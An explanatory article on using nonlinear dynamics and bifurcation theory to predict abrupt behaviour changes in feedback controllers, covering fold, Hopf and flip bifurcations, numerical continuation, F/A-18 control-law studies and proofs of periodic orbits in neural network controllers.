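# Predicting abrupt behavior changes in learned controllers with nonlinear dynamics and bifurcation theory

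## What is a bifurcation in a feedback loop?

A feedback controller measures the state of a system and uses the measurement to choose its next action. Thermostats do this, and so does the flight software that keeps a quadrotor (a small aircraft with four rotors) level. Engineers have traditionally derived the rule for choosing actions from a model of the system. Increasingly, they train a neural network to choose the actions instead, often by reinforcement learning, in which the network improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) describes the usual task as steering a system from an initial state to a target state. Neural controllers now do this for systems that change continuously and for those that change in discrete steps.

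In nonlinear dynamics, the mathematics of systems whose response is not proportional to their input, a bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's long-run behavior when a parameter passes a critical value. Henri Poincaré introduced the term in 1885. Connecting a controller to a system creates a feedback loop, which can behave in ways that neither does alone. For example, small increases in payload weight or motor delay may have little effect until one more replaces steady flight with a growing wobble. The theory applies equally to trained networks and hand-written control laws, and several of the best demonstrations use the latter.

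### The loop as a single equation

The plant is the system that the controller acts on, whether a physical machine or a simulation of one. The policy is the rule that maps measurements to actions. Here it is usually a neural network, so "policy" and "learned controller" mean the same thing. Plant and policy together form the closed loop. If x stands for the state (for a quadrotor: position, tilt, velocity and rotation rates) and x' for its rate of change, the closed loop is

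x' = f(x, policy(x), p)

where f describes the plant's physics and p is a parameter such as a payload, a friction coefficient, a battery voltage or a weight in the network. A network with internal memory fits the same form once its memory counts as part of x.

The parameter p may drift, but slowly enough that the loop settles long before p changes appreciably. We can then use the standard method, which is to hold p fixed, find where the loop settles, change p slightly, and repeat. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) uses the term "quasi-static attractor" for the stable solution the loop would have if the drifting input were held fixed.

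An equilibrium is a state at which x' = 0. A limit cycle is a periodic motion that the loop repeats indefinitely. An attractor is any state, cycle or bounded set of states to which nearby trajectories converge. FBSwiki's *Dynamic Behavior* defines the region of attraction of an equilibrium as the set of all initial conditions that converge to it. For example, *The Simple Pendulum* (Tedrake, 2009) describes a pendulum hanging in something as thick as molasses, which returns to the bottom from every angle short of straight up. The two upright positions, half a turn either way, are unstable equilibria that mark the edges of the bottom position's region of attraction.

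Whether a bifurcation is harmful depends on which behavior the designer wanted. Walking, for example, requires a repeating cycle of movement rather than an equilibrium, and the network controlling a walking robot may need an internal cycle too. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, a 2026 study of recurrent policies (networks with memory), found that the hidden state of trained policies settled onto a closed orbit and returned to it after a disturbance.

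### Stability and eigenvalues

To find out whether an equilibrium is stable, one displaces the state slightly and asks whether the displacement grows. For small displacements only the slopes of f matter. The Jacobian collects them in a matrix J, whose entry in row i and column j is the sensitivity of the i-th rate of change to the j-th state variable. In a closed loop the slope of the network enters too. With u for the action,

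J = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂policy/∂x)

so a steeper network response at the equilibrium changes J even if the action at that exact point stays the same.

A small displacement along the eigenvector of a real eigenvalue λ of J grows or shrinks as e^(λt). A complex pair a ± ib produces a spiral that turns at angular frequency b and grows or shrinks as e^(at). The equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part and unstable if any has a positive one. If none is positive but at least one is zero, stability can't be determined from J alone and depends on the nonlinear terms of f.

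Digital controllers act at intervals, so it is often more natural to write x(t+1) = F(x(t)). Each step then multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so stability requires every eigenvalue to have absolute value below 1, which means it lies inside the unit circle in the complex plane. This agrees with the continuous-time test because, as Hunter (2011) notes in *Introduction to Dynamical Systems*, sampling a continuous linear system once per unit of time turns an eigenvalue λ into e^λ, which maps the left half of the plane into the inside of the circle.

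An equilibrium with no eigenvalue on the boundary survives any sufficiently small change to the system. In smooth dynamics, an equilibrium can therefore bifurcate only at parameter values where an eigenvalue reaches the boundary. Networks of ReLU units, whose response has a kink, also allow border-collision bifurcations, in which the eigenvalues can jump across the boundary.

### Fold, Hopf and flip

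In a fold, also known as a saddle-node bifurcation, a stable equilibrium meets an unstable one and both vanish. A single real eigenvalue passes through zero. The standard example has one state variable:

x' = p − x²

For positive p, the system has two equilibria, +√p and −√p. The Jacobian is the single number −2x. At the upper equilibrium it equals −2√p, so small disturbances decay at rate 2√p. At the lower equilibrium they grow at the same rate. With p = 1, the decay rate is 2, and a small disturbance near the upper equilibrium shrinks to about 37% of its size in half a time unit. With p = 0.0025, the rate is 0.1, and the same reduction takes ten time units.

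The gap between the two equilibria is also 2√p. If a push carries x below −√p, x does not return, so the largest downward push the loop can absorb falls from 2 to 0.1 over the same range of p. Because of the square root, the gap and the recovery rate shrink fastest as p nears zero. Halving p from 1 to 0.5 lowers the recovery rate by less than a third. At p = 0 the equilibria merge, and when p is negative x falls without limit, though the fall can be slow at first. At p = −0.0025 the state takes about 63 time units to pass the place where the equilibrium used to be, and for most of that time an observer would see little wrong.

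A load can produce a fold in a real machine. In Tedrake's heavily damped pendulum, increasing a constant torque raises the stable resting position and lowers the unstable one until they meet with the arm horizontal. When the torque exceeds the maximum torque from gravity, the pendulum rotates forever. Folds also cause hysteresis, so once the state has moved to another attractor, restoring the old parameter value does not necessarily bring it back.

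The fold is the typical way for equilibria to appear or disappear. Besides a zero eigenvalue, it requires only that the dynamics have some curvature in the critical direction and some dependence on the parameter, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Saddle-node bifurcation* entry. Other patterns need an additional condition, such as symmetry. In Tedrake's model of one neuron that feeds back on itself, x' = −x + tanh(wx), a single equilibrium splits into three as the weight w passes 1. This pitchfork bifurcation depends on the exact symmetry between x and −x. Hunter shows that an arbitrarily small constant term breaks it into one smooth branch and a separate fold. Trained networks are seldom exactly symmetric, so one should expect a fold in the trained loop where an idealized model has a pitchfork.

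In a Hopf bifurcation, a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses the imaginary axis, and the equilibrium gives way to an oscillation. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hopf bifurcation* entry distinguishes two cases. In the supercritical case, a small stable cycle appears around the equilibrium as it loses stability. The cycle has radius √β, where β measures the distance past the critical point in suitably scaled coordinates, so the oscillation starts small and grows gradually with the parameter. In the subcritical case, an unstable cycle surrounds the equilibrium before the critical point and shrinks onto it as the parameter reaches the critical value. The state then leaves for a distant attractor, if one exists. An engineer cannot determine which case will occur from the eigenvalue crossing alone, because it depends on the nonlinear terms.

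Delay is a common source of such oscillations, because a correction that arrives late can push the system in the direction it is already going. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) analyzes flights in which real quadrotors spun at up to 2,000 degrees per second. The delay between motor command and motor response, coupled with the spin, produced roll and pitch oscillations that grew until the aircraft crashed. The quadrotors ran conventional flight software, not a learned policy, and the growing oscillations alone do not establish which bifurcation they crossed. The paper uses "loss of control" in the aerospace sense, meaning the closed loop's failure to hold the desired behavior, not an AI system escaping human oversight.

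A flip bifurcation requires discrete time. Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, lists three ways for an eigenvalue to leave the unit circle. At +1, a displacement grows in one direction, as in a fold. If a complex pair leaves, the displacement rotates as it grows. This is a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the discrete counterpart of a Hopf bifurcation. At −1, the flip, the displacement changes sign at every step and each overshoot is larger than the last. Typically, a two-step alternation then replaces the equilibrium, and the loop settles on it if the alternation is stable.

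Very small networks can produce all of these behaviors. In *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules*, Lynch and Borresen (2016) studied simple neural modules with feedback but no plant attached. They varied the modules' weights, biases and response slopes, and found folds with hysteresis, Neimark–Sacker bifurcations, and flips leading into and out of chaos.

### A one-neuron controller

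Now attach one. Take as the plant an integrator, a system whose state y changes at a rate proportional to the command: y' = bu, where b is the strength of the actuator. A cart that obeys velocity commands is an example, with y its distance from the target. The policy is a single neuron, u = −a tanh(wy), with input weight w and output weight a. The function tanh is S-shaped, with slope 1 at zero and limits of −1 and +1. The controller reads y every h seconds and holds its command until the next reading, so each interval changes y by −hba tanh(wy). Measuring the state in units of 1/w, that is, setting x = wy, leaves a single number in the equation:

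x(t+1) = x(t) − k tanh(x(t)), with k = a · w · b · h

The target x = 0 is an equilibrium, and the multiplier there is 1 − k. It lies between −1 and 1 exactly when k lies between 0 and 2. Within that range the loop returns from every starting state, because the correction always points toward zero and is always smaller than 2|x|, so the distance |x| falls at every step. (A quantity that falls along every trajectory in this way is a Lyapunov function, and it amounts to a proof of convergence.)

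At k = 2 the multiplier reaches −1 and the loop undergoes a flip bifurcation. Above k = 2, the controller overshoots a small error by more than the error itself, but the overshoot stops growing because tanh levels off. The state settles into an alternation in which each correction takes x to −x, so 2x = k tanh(x). For k = 2.5 the solution is x ≈ 0.89. Starting from 0.10, the state goes through −0.15, 0.22, −0.32, 0.46, −0.61, 0.75, −0.84 and 0.87 before settling into an alternation between about 0.89 and −0.89.

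| k | Multiplier at the origin | What a small disturbance does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | halves at each step |
| 1.0 | 0 | all but vanishes in one step |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | halves at each step, changing sign |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | changes sign and takes about 7 steps to halve |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | grows into an alternation of about ±0.39 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | grows into an alternation of about ±0.89 |

Near the critical value k = 2, the loop behaves like Hunter's textbook example of a flip bifurcation, with x rescaled. Replacing tanh(x) with x − x³/3 turns the loop into x(t+1) = −(1 + μ)x + (k/3)x³, where μ = k − 2. Hunter's equation is the same except that the coefficient of the cubic term is 1. The amplitude of the alternation grows as the square root of μ, so the loss of stability is soft, meaning that just past k = 2 the loop alternates close to its target. The alternation stays stable for every k above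 2.

Without saturation, which caps the controller's output, a feedback loop can diverge. *Optimization of fluid mixing by reinforcement learning using limit cycles* (2026) includes a policy that sets the torque on a vessel as an uncapped weighted sum of the vessel's current and previous angular velocities. For some values of the two weights, the velocity and the reward both diverged, and learning could not proceed.

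In the formula k = a · w · b · h, only a and w belong to the network. Suppose a = 1, w = 3 and b = 5, and the controller runs ten times a second, so that k = 1.5 and the loop is stable. If a busy processor slows the controller to six readings a second, k rises to 2.5 and the loop alternates. The threshold is 7.5 readings a second. Installing a motor two-thirds stronger has the same effect at the original rate. Neither change alters the network's weights, so inspecting them would show no difference.

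This flip depends on the sampling. If the neuron acted continuously, the loop would be y' = −ab tanh(wy), which is stable for any positive gain. A continuous system with one state variable moves steadily toward or away from an equilibrium and, as Tedrake notes, cannot oscillate. An analysis that treats a sampled controller as continuous would therefore miss the flip.

Learned controllers commonly run with fixed weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers a Novel Control Algorithm for Mitigating Flow-Induced Vibrations* (2026), for example, froze the policy after training and replaced its random exploration with the mean action before using it to damp two vibrating cylinders. Freezing the policy prevents further learning from changing it, but b and h can still change.

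### A changed parameter, a push, and sensitivity to initial conditions

A disturbance can also cause an abrupt departure without a bifurcation, by pushing the loop out of its region of attraction. In the fold example at p = 0.0025, the loop rests at x = 0.05 and the edge of the region is at x = −0.05. A gust that subtracts 0.11 from x pushes it past that edge, and x runs away even though p hasn't changed. At p = 1, the loop would recover from the same gust. Ashwin and colleagues call the two mechanisms bifurcation-induced and noise-induced tipping. *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains a simulated case of each. In both, a hand-designed controller balances a pendulum on a moving cart by repeatedly optimizing its next actions against a model of the plant.

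For the changed parameter, they multiplied the gravitational torque that topples the pendulum by a factor d and kept the controller's design the same. At d = 2.5 the pendulum stayed up in all 100 runs, but its average angular error was more than three times as large as at d = 2. At d = 3 it fell in 98 of 100 runs, after 4.4 seconds on average. For the push, they cut the cart's mass from 2 kg to 0.1 kg. Without measurement noise the loop still balanced the pendulum, even from a tilted start, so the upright equilibrium remained stable. With a little noise the pendulum fell in every run, within 0.6 seconds on average. At 0.2 kg the same noise toppled it in only one of 100 runs.

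The light cart also shows how the two mechanisms combine. Noise caused the fall, but ordinary noise was enough only because the cart's mass had been reduced. An investigator who looks only at the last second will blame the gust and miss the change in mass.

A parameter can also cause an abrupt change by moving too fast, even if every value it passes through is harmless when held fixed. Ashwin and colleagues demonstrate this with x' = (x + λ)² − μ, where μ is a positive constant and λ rises at a steady rate r. Each fixed λ has a stable equilibrium, which moves as λ changes. In the moving coordinate y = x + λ, the equation becomes y' = y² − (μ − r), which has a fold at r = μ. Above that rate, the state can no longer track the moving equilibrium. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) traces the first reported examples of such rate-induced tipping to ecology. The definition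 of the drifting parameter includes the word "slowly" because an analysis at fixed p does not show the effect of a payload that shifts in a tenth of a second.

A loop can be sensitive to initial conditions while its parameters stay constant and nothing disturbs it. In a chaotic system, two trajectories that start almost together separate exponentially fast on average, at a rate measured by the largest Lyapunov exponent, yet both remain in a bounded region. Solutions of x' = x also separate exponentially, as Hunter notes, but they are not chaotic because they go to infinity, and chaos requires boundedness by definition. A chaotic loop can stay on the same attractor indefinitely, with no transition, and still be unpredictable in detail beyond a short horizon.

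In the one-neuron loop at k = 2.5, starts at +0.01 and −0.01 lead to opposite phases of the alternation, 1.78 apart at every step, because they lie on either side of a boundary between phases. This can be mistaken for extreme sensitivity, but starts at 0.010 and 0.011 lead to the same phase, and the difference between them dies out. The cause of a failure is easy to check in a simulation by holding the parameters at their current values, switching off the noise, and restarting the loop several times close to the desired equilibrium. If the loop leaves, the equilibrium has lost its stability or no longer exists. If it returns every time, the earlier failure required a disturbance or a parameter that moved too fast.

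## How are bifurcations located by computation?

Restarting a simulation near the target shows whether the loop is stable at its current settings, but not how close those settings are to a bifurcation. Repeating the test over a range of parameter values is slow, because simulations take longest to settle near the bifurcations of interest. It also misses unstable equilibria, including the one involved in a fold, because simulated states move away from them.

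Numerical continuation solves directly for equilibria, both stable and unstable, and follows them as a parameter changes. *Numerical continuation and bifurcation analysis in aircraft design* (Sharma, Coetzee and colleagues, 2014) describes the result as a map of the system's solutions.

### Following a branch of equilibria

The engineer first chooses a parameter to vary and finds one equilibrium, for instance by simulating until the loop settles. Newton's method then refines this estimate by replacing f with a linear approximation at the current guess, solving for the zero of that approximation, and repeating with the zero as the new guess.

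Once a solver has found an equilibrium at one value of the parameter p, it can change p slightly and solve again, starting from that equilibrium. This works until the branch reaches a fold. In the standard example, x' = p − x², the solver can follow the equilibrium x = √p as p decreases toward 0, but no equilibrium exists for p < 0. The solver fails there, and the failure alone doesn't show whether the equilibrium has vanished or the starting guess was poor.

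Continuation gets past the fold by treating p as another unknown and measuring progress along the curve of equilibria. Suppose the current point is (x₀, p₀), and let (v, q) be a tangent to the curve there with length 1, where v is the change in x and q the change in p. The prediction is a step of length s along the tangent, to (x₀ + sv, p₀ + sq). This point usually lies slightly off the curve, so Newton's method corrects it by solving two conditions together:

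f(x, p) = 0

v·(x − x₀) + q(p − p₀) = s

The pseudo-arclength condition fixes how far the solution must advance in the tangent direction, so the parameter p can stop and reverse, as it does at a fold.

In the example, the solver starts at x = 0.2, p = 0.04 and takes a step of 0.3 toward the fold. The tangent is (−0.928, −0.371), so the prediction is x = −0.079, p = −0.071. No equilibrium exists at that p, but the correction still succeeds because it can change p as well as x. It arrives at x = −0.112, p = 0.013, which is on the unstable branch, so the solver has gone around the fold in a single step.

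At each point the software also computes test functions, which pass through zero at a bifurcation. For a fold, it can use the determinant of the Jacobian J, which is the product of the eigenvalues. In the example, J is the single number −2x, which changes from −0.4 to +0.22 in the step above. The sign change means there is a bifurcation between the two points, and the software takes shorter steps to locate it.

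A Hopf point needs a different test, because a complex pair crosses the imaginary axis without any eigenvalue becoming zero. One test is to add the eigenvalues in every possible pair and multiply the sums together. A pair ±ib adds up to zero, so the product is zero at a Hopf point. The product is also zero for a real pair such as +2 and −2, so the software has to rule out this case. In discrete time, the test for a flip is whether an eigenvalue equals −1.

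After finding a bifurcation, the software can add the condition "test function = 0" to the equations, let a second parameter vary, and trace the stability boundary. For the one-neuron loop, this boundary can be calculated by hand. With network weights a = 1 and w = 3, the flip occurs wherever the actuator strength b times the sampling interval h equals 2/3, so a stronger motor needs proportionally faster readings. Realistic plants seldom have such a formula, but the computed curve shows the same boundary.

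The same procedure can follow limit cycles by solving for the whole cycle and its period. The cycle's stability depends on its Floquet multipliers, the factors by which small displacements from the cycle grow or shrink over one circuit. The computed cycle is an approximation, and showing that a true cycle exists nearby requires a computer-assisted proof.

### Requirements and blind spots

Continuation requires a model, and Sharma and colleagues specify that its function f must depend smoothly on both the state and the parameter. A lookup table of aerodynamic data therefore needs smooth interpolation. A tanh network meets this condition, but a ReLU network has kinks and needs additional methods, such as an exact search for its cycles.

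They consider the method ideal for systems of up to about 20 states, and possible but harder beyond that. Network weights do not count as states, so a quadrotor model with 12 states still has 12 when a policy without memory closes the loop, even if that policy has a million weights. Evaluating f takes more computation with a large network, but the number of unknowns stays the same. A recurrent policy does add unknowns, because its memory is part of the state.

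One of their examples, shimmy in aircraft nose gear, shows both what the map contains and what a search can miss. When nose gear shimmies, the wheel assembly twists and sways as it rolls. In a seven-state model, straight rolling is stable below about 4.5 meters per second and above about 180, and it loses stability through a Hopf bifurcation at each of these speeds. The speeds come from illustrative parameter values, not a real aircraft. One Hopf point leads to a mainly twisting oscillation and the other to a mainly sideways one.

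The model also has an isola, a closed branch of cycles separate from the others. Part of it is stable, at speeds between about 31 and 108 meters per second. Continuation that starts from straight rolling and follows only connected branches won't reach it, so a continuation diagram can miss attractors. The engineer has to find a point on the isola another way, usually by simulating from varied initial states. Sharma and colleagues also had to use simulation for motions that combine two frequencies, which continuation does not readily handle.

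### Aircraft at high angles of attack

Flight dynamics was an early test of the method. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is large, the aerodynamic forces become strongly nonlinear. An aircraft may then jump from one steady motion to another, and undoing the control input may not bring it back. In *Global Stability and Control Analysis of Aircraft at High Angles-of-Attack*, a 1977 report for the US Office of Naval Research, Mehra, Kessel and Carroll criticized linearized analysis for giving only local information about such flight. They computed equilibrium and bifurcation surfaces for three aircraft. The surfaces covered the deflections of the elevator, aileron and rudder, along with five states: three rotation rates, the angle of attack, and sideslip (the angle at which air meets the aircraft from the side).

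Carroll and Mehra (1982), in *Bifurcation and Limit Cycle Analysis of Nonlinear Systems*, applied continuation to stall, spin entry and wing rock (a sustained rolling oscillation), and extended it to detect stable limit cycles and analyze their stability. Jahnke and Culick (1988), in *Application of dynamical systems theory to nonlinear aircraft dynamics*, used the method to predict jumps and the onset of periodic motion in a generic swept-wing fighter. Jahnke (1990), in a thesis of the same title, applied it to three more models, including the F-14. Such analyses identify specific control settings to avoid. For example, Kolb (2017), in *Bifurcation Analysis of the Flight Dynamics of a Fighter Aircraft*, plotted the bifurcations of a fighter model against elevator angle and throttle, and found a critical Hopf point at about −14.3 degrees and 53% throttle.

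This gave the aircraft engineers a list of motions and the control settings that lead to them. For a NASA model of a small-scale airliner without a feedback controller, varying the elevator angle alone produced a map of ordinary symmetric flight, a steep spiral, a steady spin and oscillating spins. Military engineers had used the method for years to judge controllers, but in 2014 Sharma and colleagues described its use in the wider aircraft industry as still limited.

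### Two F/A-18 control laws compared

A continuation diagram gives the eigenvalues at each equilibrium but not the size of its region of attraction. Studies of the US Navy's F/A-18 Hornet have examined both local stability and the region of attraction. With its original, hand-designed control law, the aircraft could enter a "falling leaf", in which it rapidly rolled and yawed back and forth while its angle of attack and sideslip swung widely. Validation before the aircraft entered service had not revealed this motion. In 2001 Boeing and the Navy revised the law, again by hand, to add feedback from sideslip and its rate of change. Flight tests showed that the revision suppressed the motion.

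Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, in *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Controllers to the Falling-Leaf Mode*, compared the original and revised control laws using linear methods. The gain margin is how much the feedback strength can change before the equilibrium loses stability, and the phase margin is how much lag can be added before it does. Certification typically requires at least 6 decibels and 45 degrees. In the flight condition with the worst margins, the rudder loop had 20.8 decibels and 68.7 degrees under the original law and 20.5 decibels and 69.5 degrees under the revised one, so these margins alone give no reason to prefer the revision.

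A companion paper with the same title, Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas (2011), estimated the region of attraction in a 35-degree banked turn by looking for the largest ellipsoid of starting states from which the aircraft returns to that turn. They used a Lyapunov function to find an ellipsoid size that is guaranteed to be safe. To find an upper limit, they ran two million simulations per control law and recorded the smallest ellipsoid on which they found a failure.

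| Measure, in coordinated turns | Original law | Revised law |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gain change tolerated in all channels (35° bank) | about ±9.2 dB | about ±9.2 dB |
| Simultaneous phase change tolerated in all channels (35° bank) | about ±52° | about ±52° |
| Smallest destabilizing model error that couples the channels, relative to the control signal (worst of four turns) | 54% | 82% |
| Size of the largest recoverable ellipsoid (35° bank) | 2.006 to 2.298 | 4.299 to 5.895 |

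The size in the last row is a squared distance, so the revised law's safe ellipsoid extends about 46% further in every direction. With the other states at their values for the turn, the aircraft recovers from about 21 degrees of sideslip instead of 14. The ellipsoid's volume in the model's seven dimensions is 14.3 times as large.

The third row comes from μ-analysis, a linear method that allows for errors in several channels at once. Its result also favored the revised law, so this linear method did detect the difference that the standard margins missed. In both papers the analysts already knew which law had worked in flight, so their task was easier than predicting a falling leaf in advance.

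Chakraborty and colleagues also computed the ellipsoids from a simplified model, which replaced the dynamics with cubic polynomials and left out the limits on how far and how fast the control surfaces move. When they simulated the complete model from many starting states inside the safe ellipsoids, it recovered every time. Each safe ellipsoid took more than seven hours to compute, and they put the method's practical limit at about 7 to 10 state variables, fewer than continuation can handle.

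### Testing trained networks at an equilibrium

The first step of continuation is already informative for a learned controller. In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021) trained networks to imitate optimal control of an unstable fluid-like system with 64 states and two control inputs. They trained ten networks of each type on each size of training set, which ranged from 8 to 128 optimal trajectories. For each network, they solved for an equilibrium near the target and checked the eigenvalues of the closed-loop Jacobian there, which was exact because the networks were smooth.

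Standard networks were locally stable only if they had reached high test accuracy, which took a large training set. This is probably because J depends on the slope of the policy, whereas test accuracy measures only how close the network's actions are to the optimal ones.

The remedy was to build a conventional controller into the network: the linear quadratic regulator, which is optimal for the linearized plant. Two of the new designs add a network's output to the regulator's, then subtract a constant so that the target is exactly an equilibrium. These networks were locally stable even with the smallest training sets.

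Passing the Jacobian test did not guarantee that a controller would work from every starting state, so Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues also simulated every controller from 100 states at the edge of the training region. Some standard networks failed from at least one of these states despite very good test accuracy. In one simulation, the state tracked the optimal path until about time 15 and then became unstable. All the networks of the two new designs stabilized the system from every starting state.

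These tests kept the plant's parameters fixed, so they do not show how near any network was to a bifurcation. Neither this study nor the aircraft work ran a full continuation on a trained deep policy, and the neural modules in which Lynch and Borresen found folds and flips had no plant. Nothing in the method prevents a full continuation for a smooth policy and a plant with a dozen states. The engineer would start from the equilibrium already found by the Jacobian test and vary a payload or a motor constant. Continuation would be much harder for a policy that takes camera images as input, because the model would have to include a smooth description of how the image changes with the state.

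### A predicted bifurcation in an adaptive controller

In *Formalizing Neuromorphic Control Systems*, Medvedeva, Franci and Castaños (2025) predicted a bifurcation in a controller that adjusts itself, although they designed its rules by hand rather than training it. Neuromorphic controllers communicate in brief pulses, as nerve cells do. Theirs keeps a pendulum swinging at a chosen amplitude by pushing it each time it passes the bottom. At the peak of the swing, a one-bit signal indicates whether the amplitude is too large or too small, and the controller shortens or lengthens its next push accordingly. The adaptation gain γ sets the size of this adjustment. The push length also decays by a fixed proportion each half-swing.

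If the adjustments are slow compared with the swing, a single equation describes the error e in the push length:

e(k+1) = g₁e(k) − g₀ − g₂ sign(e(k))

Here g₁ is the fraction of the push length that survives a half-swing, g₀ is the loss at the target length, and g₂ is the adjustment, which is proportional to γ. If g₂ is less than g₀, the adjustments can't make up for the loss, and the push length settles below its target. If g₂ is greater, the length reaches its target but can't stay there. The change is predicted at g₂ = g₀, which corresponds to γ = 0.0075 in their example. They simulated the full pendulum at gains close to this value and found that the reduced equation matched it reasonably well, provided γ was not too large. They left experimental results to a later paper.

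They call the bifurcation Hopf-like because a stable equilibrium gives way to an oscillation, but the mechanism is closer to a border collision. As γ rises, the equilibrium moves toward e = 0, where the one-bit signal switches, but its multiplier remains g₁, about 0.92 for their values. A test function that detects when an eigenvalue reaches the unit circle would therefore miss the bifurcation. The oscillation is also already sizable when it appears, whereas after a supercritical Hopf bifurcation it would start small. Just above the threshold, the leak and the adjustment both shorten a push that is slightly too long. According to the reduced equation, its length falls to about 16% below the target before rising again.

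Below the threshold, increasing γ reduces the steady error, which reaches zero at the bifurcation. An engineer who knows the required push length and tunes γ only for accuracy will therefore raise it to the value where oscillation begins.

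## Do trained neural controllers hide oscillations and chaos?

Continuation can miss attractors. Average reward, the usual score for a trained policy, can miss them too, because a few bad runs hardly change the mean of a hundred. Researchers have therefore searched trained control loops directly for unwanted oscillations and measured how quickly nearby trajectories separate.

### Searching for bad trajectories

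In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) studied controllers on two simulated benchmarks, balancing a pendulum upright and swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. They trained a deep network for each task by reinforcement learning. Because engineers often prefer controllers they can read, the team also built short formulas and networks of 10 or 25 neurons, fitted them to the deep network's actions, and then tuned them for reward. For the pendulum, they added a formula published by other researchers.

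The pendulum simulator used in training advances the motion in small time steps. At each step it updates the velocity, then uses the new velocity to update the angle (the semi-implicit Euler scheme). The explicit Euler scheme uses the old velocity instead. Both approximate the same physics, so a good controller should work with either. Cyranka and colleagues switched schemes, kept the step at 0.05 seconds, and averaged the return (total reward) over 100 episodes. The best possible return is 0.

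| Pendulum controller | Training scheme | Explicit scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | −150 | −703 |
| New formula, tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 |
| New formula, tuned by evolution | −165 | −659 |
| 10-neuron network | −157 | −304 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |

In the training simulator, the published formula looked as good as the deep network. Only the change of scheme revealed the difference.

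They used an evolutionary search to find the trajectories responsible. The search draws starting states from a probability distribution, simulates each one, shifts the distribution toward the states with the largest accumulated penalty, and repeats. For the pendulum, the penalty is the negative of the reward. For the cart, they added the squared velocities and switched off the rule that ends an episode when the cart leaves its track. Without these changes, the search would miss a controller that balances the pole while the cart speeds away.

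Some of the worst scores are less alarming than they look. One new formula scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, or −π² per step, which is the reward for a pendulum hanging motionless. The formula outputs zero torque in that state, so a pendulum that starts exactly there stays there.

A more serious fault of the published formula is that the pendulum can spin forever under the explicit scheme, completing one turn every 28 steps, or 1.4 seconds. An orbit like this could be an artifact of the simulator. Rychlik (2026), in *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis*, proved that Heun's method, another common scheme, can create such artifacts. Applied to a system with two state variables, it produced an attracting four-step cycle that the continuous system doesn't have.

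The pendulum's spin probably belongs to the continuous system, and the training simulator's coarse time step hid it. I infer this because the two integration schemes converge as the step shrinks from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds, with the time per turn rising from 1.66 to 1.84 seconds under the explicit scheme and falling from 2.02 to 1.87 under the semi-implicit one.

The controller also acts once per time step, so the step size plays the same role as h in the one-neuron loop. In the training simulator, all 100 test trajectories of the published formula reached the upright equilibrium. At a step of 0.01 seconds, the same scheme has a spinning orbit. A bifurcation probably occurs at a step size between the training simulator's and 0.01 seconds, but Cyranka and colleagues did not locate it.

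### Proving that an orbit exists

A simulation that seems to repeat may be drifting too slowly to notice. To rule this out, Cyranka and colleagues turned each candidate into a system of equations. An orbit of m steps is a list of states in which each is the image of the one before, and the first is the image of the last. Let X be the whole list and G(X) the list of mismatches, so that an exact orbit is a solution of G(X) = 0. (For a spinning pendulum, the last state has to match the first up to a whole number of turns.) They then considered the map

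T(X) = X − A·G(X)

where the matrix A approximates the inverse of G's Jacobian. This is nearly a step of Newton's method. The proof needs two bounds: Y, on how far T moves the candidate, and Z < 1, on the factor by which T can stretch distances within a radius r of the candidate. If Y/(1 − Z) is no larger than r, then T maps a ball around the candidate into itself and pulls its points together. By the contraction mapping theorem, the ball contains exactly one point that T leaves in place, and this point is an exact orbit.

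In the one-neuron loop at k = 2.5, for example, the alternation between x and −x solves G(x) = 2x − 2.5 tanh(x) = 0. With A = 1.3, applying T once to the candidate 0.89 moves it by about 0.00197. Within 0.01 of the candidate, T shrinks the distance between any two points to at most 3% of its original size. Dividing 0.00197 by 1 − 0.03 gives about 0.00203, so an exact alternation exists within 0.0021 of 0.89.

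Computers round numbers, so ordinary arithmetic can't prove such bounds. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds outward, so the resulting interval always contains the true value. The program also stopped with an error whenever an interval touched a kink or a division by zero. A completed calculation therefore proved that G was smooth wherever the argument required it.

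With this method, they proved that the deep cart-pole controller has a periodic orbit, to their knowledge the first such proof for a deep network controller. In this orbit, the pole wobbles within 0.062 radians (about 3.5 degrees) of upright and repeats its motion roughly every 0.7 seconds. An oscillation may not last a whole number of time steps, so they treated the step size as an extra unknown and found exact orbits at about 0.0098 seconds. The proof therefore does not cover the exact 0.01-second step used in training.

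The theorem establishes that an orbit exists, but not that it attracts nearby states. Cyranka and colleagues inferred attraction because their search had found the orbit using only forward simulation. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, later used interval arithmetic to prove both existence and local attraction in a much larger loop, where a language model with half a billion parameters receives its own averaged output as its next input. That loop has no plant, but it has 896 state variables, so periodic-orbit proofs are possible for systems with far more state variables than a cart and pole.

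### Simple and deep controllers compared

Switching schemes changed the cart-pole return from a given starting state by 1.7 on average for the deep network, 87 for the 25-neuron network and 122 for a formula. On the pendulum, the search found no stable periodic orbit for the deep network, while the gradient-tuned formula was proved to have an orbit even in its own training simulator. Cyranka and colleagues concluded that controllers with more parameters are more robust, contrary to the hope that simpler ones would be safer.

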